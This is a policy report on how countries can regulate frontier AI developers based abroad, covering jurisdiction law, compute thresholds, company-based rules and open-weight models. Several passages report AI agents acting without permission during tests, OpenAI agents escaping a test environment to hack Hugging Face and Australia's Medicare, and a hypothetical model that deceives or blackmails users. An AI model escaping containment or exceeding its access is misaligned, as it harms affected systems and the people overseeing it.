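# Regulating frontier AI developers based abroad: concentrated risk and cross-border enforcement

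## What power does a country have over an AI developer based abroad?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nearly all of these companies are based in the United States or China, but people, firms and public bodies in other countries use their models. A government elsewhere that wants safety tests, incident reports or compensation from such a company usually has to deal with an offshore developer, one whose headquarters, staff and training computers are all outside its territory. The developer's home country is the state where it is based, and the regulating country is the state that wants to impose duties on it.

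A country's power over a foreign AI developer depends partly on who trained the model, who runs it, and whose machines it runs on. The rest depends on international law, which distinguishes between making rules for foreigners and enforcing them.

### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. The first is usually the most expensive. A large cluster of chips processes an enormous amount of text, images and computer code, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts that material well. The developer then trains the model on worked examples and on answers graded by people or other models, to teach it to follow instructions, solve harder problems and refuse certain requests. After this training, the company tests the model. Its own staff often start using the model before it is released to customers, which is called internal deployment.

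A foreign regulator sees little of the early stages of a model's development, because nothing has yet gone on sale in its market, but these stages can still cause harm. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) had acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

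The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which others can build into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these. Some legislators identify frontier models by a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25.

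Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests to those servers, and whoever runs them can keep records, refuse a request or cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. No one can recall the copies. A government also can't rely on the model's original safety training, because fine-tuning (further training, here by a third party) removes the controls built into the model, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Controls outside the model, such as a platform's filters, can survive, but they don't apply when someone runs the model at home.

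### How a model reaches a country

The company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers. Ansari separates four roles: the developer, the deployer (who offers the model to others or puts it into a product), the end user, and the person who fine-tunes a model or builds software around it. Each may be in a different country. The table sorts the routes by who is within the regulator's physical reach, meaning the people, premises, bank accounts and machines in its country that its officials can question, search, freeze or seize.

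| Route | What happens | Within physical reach | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or programming interface | Users send requests over the internet to the developer's servers | The users; a local office or bank account, if the developer has one | The developer's management, the weights and usually the servers |
| Cloud reseller | A cloud company offers the model among its other services | The reseller's local staff and data centres, where it has them; its business customers | The developer |
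| Local product built on the model | A bank, hospital or software firm puts the model inside its own service | The deployer | The developer, and any change it makes to the model |
| Downloaded weights | Someone runs a copy on their own machine | Whoever runs the copy, if the authorities can find them | The developer, which cannot switch the copy off either |
| Agent acting from abroad | An agent run in another country enters or disrupts local computers | The affected computers and their owners | The developer, the agent's operator and the machines it runs on |

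On the first route, a regulator's power depends on whether the developer chooses to have a presence in the country. A company that sells to local banks and ministries will tend to want salespeople there, and the regulator can reach those people, their office and their contracts. A company that only lets residents sign up on a website may have nothing in the country.

Cloud resellers look more promising, since the large ones own buildings and equipment in many countries. Ansari reports a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues that cloud companies should act as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for governments, much as banks do under money-laundering law. The proposal fits training best, because a few identifiable customers rent many chips for a long time. Serving a finished model means handling vast numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs, and nobody has worked out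 in detail how a cloud company would vet them.

A country has the most power over AI products made by firms within its borders. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish "developer states", where companies build the underlying models, from "deployer states", where businesses adapt them. They are fairly hopeful about deployer states, which can penalise firms in their own jurisdiction without another government's help. They also expect these firms to be numerous and fairly small, so that no handful of them could outspend the regulator or hire away its staff. They expect this advantage to shrink if the market for AI products becomes concentrated.

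The last row of the table differs from the others because no sale or sign-up takes place in the country, so the victim may be the only party on the regulator's territory. Australia faced this problem in September 2026, when its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

### Three powers and the Lotus judgment

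Lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean a state's authority over people, things and events, and they commonly divide it into three powers. The American Society of International Law gives the definitions from an influential American restatement of the subject. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make one's law apply to someone, which a parliament uses when it requires safety tests from an AI developer. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to subject someone to one's courts or tribunals, which a court uses when it hears an injured person's claim against the developer. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel someone to comply or to punish them if they do not, which an official uses when searching the developer's office or freezing its account. Some writers treat adjudication as part of the other two, but this makes little difference here. The important gap for this section is between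 the power to prescribe and the power to enforce.

The classic authority on that gap is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas off the island of Mytilene, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court.

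France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law permitted it. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court sided with Turkey, reasoning that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people and acts abroad. It also relied on a narrower ground. Demons had been on a French ship, but the effects of his alleged negligence fell on a Turkish one, which the court treated as equivalent to Turkish territory. The court knew of no rule requiring a state to consider only where the offender was. A regulator whose citizens are harmed by a model trained abroad would reason in much the same way.

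The Permanent Court of International Justice was far stricter about the use of force. It held that the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is a ban on using force or authority of any kind on another country's soil unless some rule allows it. Turkey had kept within that limit because its police arrested Demons in Constantinople, where his ship had sailed. If the *Lotus* had gone to Marseille instead, Turkey would have had the same right to legislate but no defendant to try. According to France, the prosecution rested on an article of the Turkish penal code, which applied to foreigners who had offended abroad only if the authorities arrested them in Turkey.

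Most lawyers now think the half of the judgment on law-making gives states too much freedom. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, finds that states in practice rely on a recognised connection to the matter. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a paper by European and Chinese legal scholars, also concludes that a state needs a "linking point" before it can regulate foreigners' conduct abroad. It notes that governments state a legal basis when they legislate in this way, and that other governments object when the claim goes too far. The accepted connections are territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim and a threat to the state's vital interests. For the gravest crimes, such as genocide, no connection is needed.

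An offshore developer is a national of its home country, so a different country that wants to regulate it will usually claim jurisdiction on the ground that the developer sells a service in its territory or that the harm occurs there. Selling a service is the safer ground. Harm alone is more doubtful, because states have accepted effects alone as a basis for jurisdiction mainly in economic fields such as competition law, and van Benthem and colleagues warn that online almost everything can arguably affect almost everything else. Even if the regulating country's claim is valid, the home country may still apply its own law to the same training run, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which country should give way.

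A state still may not enforce its laws on foreign soil without the host state's consent. Ryngaert counts arrests, the seizure of evidence and the inspection of facilities among the prohibited acts. States have broken this rule, as Israel did when its agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the abduction. The host state can consent case by case or in advance, by treaty. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for instance, lets the authorities of one member obtain data stored in another if a person with lawful authority over the data voluntarily agrees.

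Lawyers disagree about whether a country may order a firm within its reach, such as an AI company, to hand over data the firm controls on servers abroad. Western states increasingly issue such orders, which let them obtain evidence without sending officials across a border. Ryngaert regards the legality of these orders as unsettled, and van Benthem and colleagues think it may be too early to speak of a new customary rule. Either way, a country can use this method only if someone in its territory can receive the order.

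A country can often lawfully regulate a foreign AI developer, and its courts may find that the developer has broken the law. But its officials cannot enter the developer's offices abroad, question its staff there, seize its records or switch off its computers unless the government of that country agrees. If the developer also keeps no people, money or equipment in the regulating country, and its own government does not help, no one can directly force it to obey.

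### Middle powers and the point of creation

Most countries that have begun to write rules for these models are in this position. Schwab and colleagues call them AI middle powers, which they define by a country's place in the AI economy. A middle power currently hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models as companies create them, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how others deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Other writers reserve the label for the richest economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues' broader definition includes Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil as well as Japan, Australia and the European Union, which is already a powerful regulator.

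Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. They class a jurisdiction as a middle power if, on outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least that much computation. France and Canada are close cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but with less computation than the threshold. The United Kingdom also counts as a middle power, although Google DeepMind, part of the American company Alphabet, has its headquarters in London. British officials therefore have some of a frontier developer's researchers within physical reach, even though the country hosts no frontier developer under this definition.

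Control over training matters because every product built on a model inherits what training put into it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer settles once, in one place, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. The government of the country where the model is trained could inspect the training run, question the engineers or order a halt. A middle power elsewhere can write a rule about training, as the EU has done, but it has to rely on the developer's cooperation, or on some penalty within its own borders, to make the rule effective.

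The laws these countries have written so far reflect their position. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found across their twenty jurisdictions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 concern outcomes. An evaluator can check for a dangerous capability before release, but a ban on a use can be enforced only after somebody has misused the model, and generally against the user or the deployer.

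A model's capability can now grow after training, and Ansari describes three ways this happens. The model can spend more computation on each answer, developers can add software that gives it tools and memory, and engineers can compress it to run on consumer hardware. In his illustration, an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. Some of the added capability comes from local firms, which a middle power's officials can visit, but some arises on laptops that they will never find. A threshold based on training computation misses both. The local firms also still start from a model whose training data and refusals someone else chose.

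Hacker and colleagues are confident in deployer states but accept that deployers cannot mitigate every risk from a general-purpose model and that regulating the foreign developer is much harder. Only a few states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", have had the power to enforce their digital rules effectively abroad.

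## Do a few companies account for most of the risk from frontier AI?

Enforcing rules against a foreign developer is difficult, so a government should first ask how much risk successful enforcement would remove. Supporters of such rules often say that a handful of companies account for most of the danger. This combines three separate claims: dangerous capabilities appear first at a few companies, those companies can reduce the danger most cheaply, and most of the harm comes from their own conduct rather than from what customers, criminals or other firms do with their models.

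These differences affect which policies make sense. If a few companies only reach new capabilities first, a country gains much more from early warning than from the power to punish them. If they can also fix problems most cheaply, it makes sense to put duties on them even when someone else misbehaves. But if most harm comes from users, a government might do better to spend its money on police and on securing its hospitals and power stations.

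### Where new capabilities appear first

There is good evidence that a few companies reach new capabilities before anyone else, though the usual statistics support this only indirectly. In August 2026, Merchant cited a count of 73 notable AI models from the United States and China in 2024, and 13 from the rest of the world. Such a count gives a minor model the same weight as the most capable one, and it depends on which country the compiler assigns each company to. For instance, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, but another compiler might have chosen the United States.

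*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. Companies, rather than governments or universities, held about 80%, up from about 40% in 2019. The dataset covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different, especially for China, where owners disclose less.

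Counting models by the computation used to train them gets closer to what legislators care about. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and far fewer above 10^26. It estimates training computation from what companies disclose about their chips and training time, and often has to guess. The number of models above 10^25 must be much higher by now. The number of companies at the frontier has stayed small. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts it at five to ten in the United States.

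All these counts cover publicly known models, but companies also have stronger, unreleased ones. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic sells. Two weeks before Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar chart that included an unreleased model.

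A chart of general ability doesn't measure danger directly, but the two have risen together in at least one field, because a model that writes better software can also find more vulnerabilities in other people's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. When a company holds such a model for months before release, only that company can test it, and a government abroad may not know it exists.

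### Why so few companies can do it

Frontier developers need tens of thousands of specialised chips working on one job for months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. Companies in Europe or Japan can buy them, but few can afford enough.

Training a model with 10^26 operations, one of the legal thresholds, would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental. This assumes renting Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, at two dollars an hour. Each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which is within reach of many firms and some universities. These figures cover only a single successful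 run and leave out failed experiments, staff, data and the computers that later serve customers. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of the largest system in their dataset, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion.

Few people have managed a training run of this size, and most of them learned how at the companies that now employ them. These companies also hire people who study how to govern them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball both contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and by the time Carnegie published it, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and Ball to OpenAI. Ball also co-wrote the proposal for company-based rules discussed below, before he joined OpenAI.

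Revenue then helps the leaders stay ahead. A company with a better model can charge more for it and spend the money on chips for the next one. It can also use its unreleased models for its own research. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier developers as trying hard to automate large parts of AI research. If the developers succeed, the companies with the best internal models will benefit first.

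### Who can reduce the danger most cheaply

Developers' cost advantage over deployers is clearest for problems that arise in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of a model that tends to deceive or blackmail its users. The tendency would come from training, and a bank or hospital using the model would have little means of detecting it and might well be the victim. The developer can look for the problem once and correct it for every customer. If the law left the job to deployers, thousands of organisations would each have to run the same tests, most without anyone qualified to do so.

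Rules for users can also be more burdensome than they first appear. A 2025 Texas bill, House Bill 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies that used AI in decisions with a material effect on things like jobs, loans or insurance, though it exempted small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, read literally, it could have required a covered employer to write an impact assessment for posting a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. That is an extreme reading of one badly drafted bill, and a narrower law would be less burdensome. But it does illustrate that a rule about uses can affect many more people than a rule about five or ten developers.

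Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers have nonetheless put most of their binding duties on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised. This is partly because existing authorities could reach them. Some of these duties make sense anyway. Only the hospital knows whether a doctor checks the model's prescriptions before a patient takes the pills, and only the electricity company can repair the old software in its own control room. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe safety as often a property of the systems and processes around a model, which would seem to strengthen the case for regulating deployers. They respond by predicting that the frontier companies will probably build the most widely used of those systems themselves, but the amount of software that other firms now build on these models gives some reason to doubt this.

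For a middle power, the developer that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost may also be the most expensive party to regulate. The cost argument for regulating the developer is therefore strongest when it will comply willingly. A million-dollar safety test is cheap if OpenAI runs it willingly, but if a foreign regulator has to spend years in court to obtain it, a less effective rule for local deployers could be a better use of public money.

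### Whose conduct causes the harm

Developers can cause harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and it later emerged that an OpenAI agent had entered Australia's Medicare. Developers can also create risks without any model misbehaving. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly and loses it to a foreign state, and one that fails to vet its staff and has its safety systems sabotaged.

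It's much harder to show that such conduct accounts for most of the harm. Schwab and colleagues cite figures from the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI, that show 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. They treat the count as a sign of a rising trend, not as a complete picture. The count depends on what journalists and others choose to report, and it gives a fake video the same weight as a serious accident. It also can't show how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users.

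Dividing responsibility for a harm is difficult even with perfect information. Suppose a fraudster uses a closed model to impersonate bank staff, after the developer's safeguards fail and the company reselling access ignores a warning. Any of the three could have prevented the loss, so each is in a sense responsible for all of it, and their shares add up to 300%. The claim that frontier developers account for most of the risk could mean the harm they could have prevented, including this fraud, or only the harm they do themselves.

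The broader version is plausible for serious risks, since the models most capable of causing them come from a few companies. The narrower version has little support so far. Identity fraud and sexual images of children, for example, are crimes that users commit, and most countries had laws against them long before these models existed. For the largest feared harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, there is no record from which to calculate anyone's share, so any percentage is a judgement.

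### Turning concentration into a list of companies

A law that regulates the leading developers has to define them with a test that companies can apply to themselves. So far the most common test is a compute threshold, which the EU and California both use. Singer and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's.

Counting operations is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. A test based on dangerous abilities would come too late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. The threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4, and nobody believes that a model becomes dangerous on crossing it.

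In September 2024, within weeks of the veto of Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, OpenAI released two models that undermined that reasoning. They were o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less computation than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its ability came partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, and partly from extra computation when answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Such a threshold also applies to each model separately, although a developer can run hundreds of small models as a team.

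Even the count itself is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the decisions that a regulator would have to make:

- whether to include the computation that other models used to write the training material;
- whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it from a saved copy;
- how to treat a model that goes on learning after release;
- whether a small model should count as a frontier model if a larger one designed it.

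Two countries could answer differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Developers near the threshold would also have an incentive to choose the calculation that keeps them below it.

Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that many used far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the figure, 凤凰网 reports. These counts include reinforcement learning and other later training.

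Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that they probably exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, a law that covers a company once it has trained a single model above that threshold would still cover Anthropic, but a law that applies its duties only to the models above the threshold would miss most of what the company released in 2026. The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations.

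The same disclosure should also worry foreign regulators because they mostly depend on outside estimates of training computation, and those estimates were typically too high for one of the world's best-known developers. Schwab and colleagues used such third-party estimates to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Their result is probably right for most of the twenty jurisdictions, but a country could now have a developer close to the frontier and still fall below their threshold.

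A compute threshold can also cover harmless models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and in a few years models trained with that much compute may be ordinary. California's legislators anticipated this and amended Senate Bill 1047 so that it would apply only if the computation also cost at least $100 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses systemic risk.

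Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a better property of models to use. Pachocki has since suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, though for a slightly different purpose. He proposed that frontier companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A legislature could use the same measure for a threshold. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on it would have the same problem with a model like o1-mini.

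#### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company as a whole. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law can then apply to everything the company does that affects the risk, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of models. They compare this to how American law regulates banks and insurers, whose products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one.

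One practical benefit of a company-based law is that nobody has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a duty to report on each new one can lead to disputes about definitions. A company-based law could instead require the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or selling, and to report major decisions in between. The spending test should also need revising less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

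A developer might split itself into several firms that each spend $900 million to stay under a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already treat related firms as one, for instance in banking and labour law, and that this kind of split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. This is convincing for an American court dealing with an American company, but a regulator in Nairobi or Canberra would have to trace the ownership and spending of a group whose accounts are all abroad. Listed companies publish their total research spending but rarely say how much went on general-purpose models. A Chinese developer that gets cheap computing from a local government might truthfully report spending well under $1 billion.

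The larger weakness is that a developer can be dangerous on a smaller budget. One that spent $300 million a year, followed the leaders' methods and published the weights of a model nearly as capable as theirs would escape the test. The test would also subject a telephone company that spent $1.2 billion on a mediocre chatbot to rules meant for the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could cover too little if dangerous abilities spread, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They also discuss tests that combine the two methods, such as covering any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and also spends above a certain amount. Requiring both conditions would spare more harmless companies but miss more dangerous ones. Requiring only one of the two would cover more companies of both kinds.

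A law that covers the right companies may still not require them to report the right incidents. After the Hugging Face hack, California said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its frontier AI law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law was written for companies like OpenAI, which was based in the state, but its reporting duty was too narrow to cover the hack.

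### Open-weight models and cheaper training

Developers who are slightly behind the leaders and publish their weights are the most serious challenge to any short list of companies. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, based on when each group reached the same score on an index combining many tests. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind.

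A gap measured in months can understate or overstate the difference in risk between the leading companies and their followers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it examined as over the two years before, so a three-month delay now represents a larger difference in ability than it once did. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released. But a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous if it is capable enough to help someone attack a water company, for example.

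An open-weight developer may also be on the list. A Chinese company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and releases it in Europe meets the EU's threshold whether or not it publishes the weights. A regulator could require the company to test the model and remove certain abilities before publishing the weights. These steps have to happen before publication because nobody can recall the copies afterward, but they depend on the cooperation of a developer that may have no business in the regulator's country.

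Cheaper training would let more developers follow the leaders. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than more computation, and Epoch AI also says that improved software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation. The Anthropic figures looked to backslashN like very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a frontier model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, a group with a modest, unmonitored cluster may soon be able to build one.

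Nesov's more cautious reply guessed that the first version of Fable took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then could cut this to a third. Someone copying it would then still need 10^26 operations, or about $140 million in rented chips by the earlier estimate, plus knowledge of the methods. These are one commenter's guesses, but the reasoning is useful because it separates the cost of an average Claude model from the cost of the most dangerous one.

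Better algorithms may also help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many of them do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. To the extent that real techniques behave like this, each advance lowers the cost of reproducing last year's abilities but gives the biggest companies the most help in reaching new ones. Small developers would still reach dangerous capabilities, but later. Kaplan, too, still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

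### How much risk could a rule remove?

Suppose, for illustration, that the companies covered by a rule cause 80% of the risk from frontier AI, and that the rule removes 30% of their share if they all obey it. Total risk then falls by 24% (0.8 × 0.3), which leaves about three-quarters of it in place. Nobody has measured the real figures.

In this hypothetical, the original total is 100 units of risk, with 80 from covered companies and 20 from everyone else. Open-weight models from developers outside the rule then catch up.

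| Situation | Covered companies | Everyone else | Total before the rule | Net units removed | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| Risk from everyone else doubles | 80 | 40 | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Risk from everyone else quadruples | 80 | 80 | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| It quadruples, and half of the harm prevented moves to open-weight models | 80 | 80 | 160 | 12 | 7.5% |

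In the second and third rows, the rule still removes the same 24 units, but from a larger total, so a government that looked only at the percentage might abandon a useful rule. In the last row, the rule is less effective because some people who can no longer get what they want from a closed model find it elsewhere.

How much harm moves in this way depends on the sources of the covered companies' 80 units. Suppose 30 come from accidents in their own testing and internal use, and 50 from other people's misuse of their models. As long as no open-weight model can replace theirs, the rule removes 30% of each, or 24 units in total. Once one can, a determined criminal can switch to it, and in the worst case the rule prevents no misuse. It still removes 30% of the harm from accidents, or 9 units.

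A rule on the leading companies mainly delays misuse, roughly until open-weight models catch up. A few months is enough to repair some software and warn some hospitals, provided that the developer tells someone what its tests found. Open-weight models don't limit what the rule can do about accidents inside the companies. If an agent escaped from a test at OpenAI, the escape would be just as harmful, and just as preventable, even if a free model were available in another country.

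## When does one country's law apply to a developer in another?

A foreign government that wants OpenAI to prevent such an escape needs a law that applies to OpenAI. Its legislators have to choose which connection to their country brings a company under the law. Existing statutes mostly use four: the company offers a model there, someone there uses the model's output, the company does business with people there, or its conduct affects computers there. Each of these leaves out some developers, who then have no duty under the statute, however dangerous their models are.

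### Offering a model

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are established. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The provider places the model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can do this through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or another application.

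The Act therefore covers a Chinese developer with no European staff that lets Europeans download its weights. It does not cover a developer that serves only customers in Asia and blocks European users, even if someone could use its model to attack a European hospital. If a European firm builds that model into a product and sells it in Europe, the firm may have the legal duties of the model's provider. A firm that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if the changes take more than a third of the computation used for the original.

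### Using the output

Article 2 of the EU AI Act also covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a recruitment company in India uses an AI system that nobody has offered in Europe to rank job applicants for an employer in Berlin. The Act applies to the Indian company because the employer uses the ranking in the EU. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, mentions only output "intended to be used in the Union". That wording would exempt a company that couldn't have known where its output would be used, but Article 2 has no such limit.

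This clause has limited use against frontier developers because it applies to AI systems, not to models. A system is a model together with the software through which people or programs use it. The American developer whose model powers the Indian ranking tool must test that model for systemic risk if it also offers the model in Europe, but not just because a ranking reached Berlin.

### Doing business with residents

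Australia's Privacy Act 1988 applies to a foreign company that "carries on business in Australia", even if it has no office there. The company also had to have collected or held the personal information in Australia until parliament removed that condition in 2022. In 2023 a tribunal read "carries on business" broadly in a case about Clearview AI, an American company that copied photographs from the web to build a facial recognition service. The tribunal held that repeatedly fetching images from servers in Australia, as Clearview's software had done, was enough to count as carrying on business there.

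The Privacy Act would clearly cover a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to Australians and leaks their conversations. It probably would not cover one that has no Australian customers but buys Australians' photographs from an American data broker and trains a model on them in Texas. The Act protects only personal information, so a regulator couldn't use it against a model that helps people design weapons.

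Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 focuses on services that Australians can use. A 2024 standard under the Act requires certain internet services to limit material such as sexual images of children. The standard applies wherever the supplier is based, but only as far as the service is provided to users in Australia. For example, it covers a European company's image generator if Australians can access it. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the standard binds the supplier of the service, not the supplier of the model. A developer that only publishes the image generator's weights is therefore not covered. The Australian government now plans to impose duties on developers themselves.

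South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has broader wording. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it covers an American chatbot company with Korean customers but no office in the country. It might not cover a developer that has no Korean customers but whose escaped agent damages a Korean ministry's computers. The ministry wouldn't be a user of the developer's service, and the damage might not affect the Korean market.

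### Affecting computers

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data or to tamper with data in certain ways. The offences apply even when all the conduct took place abroad, if a result occurred at least partly in Australia. The accused needn't have sold anything or had any Australian users. Of the four connections, this one best fits an intrusion like the Medicare hack.

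The difficulty is proving that anyone committed a crime. For unauthorised access, a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Someone abroad who tells an AI agent to break into an Australian hospital's computers satisfies both conditions. A company whose agent escapes during a test probably doesn't, because the agent isn't a legal person and the law doesn't automatically treat its aims as the company's. A court can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, but such a culture would be hard to prove after an accident. The Attorney-General must also consent before anyone prosecutes a foreigner for conduct wholly abroad.

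### Local representatives

Even when a law clearly covers a foreign company, officials need someone to send their questions and orders to. The EU and South Korea therefore require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative to deal with the regulator on their behalf. The representative can be a person or a firm, such as a law firm.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The representative has four main tasks:

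- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years;
- hand over information when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, makes a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The AI Office can contact the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. But the representative must resign if it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, and must tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a useful warning but leaves it without a local contact just as the dispute becomes serious.

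The representative takes on little of the developer's liability under the AI Act. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, but the Act sets no equivalent fine for the provider's representative. Representatives for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that includes software for hiring or credit decisions, can face fines. A new EU directive on defective products may expose representatives to more liability. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it lets an injured person claim against a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The courts will have to decide whether an Article 54 representative counts as one.

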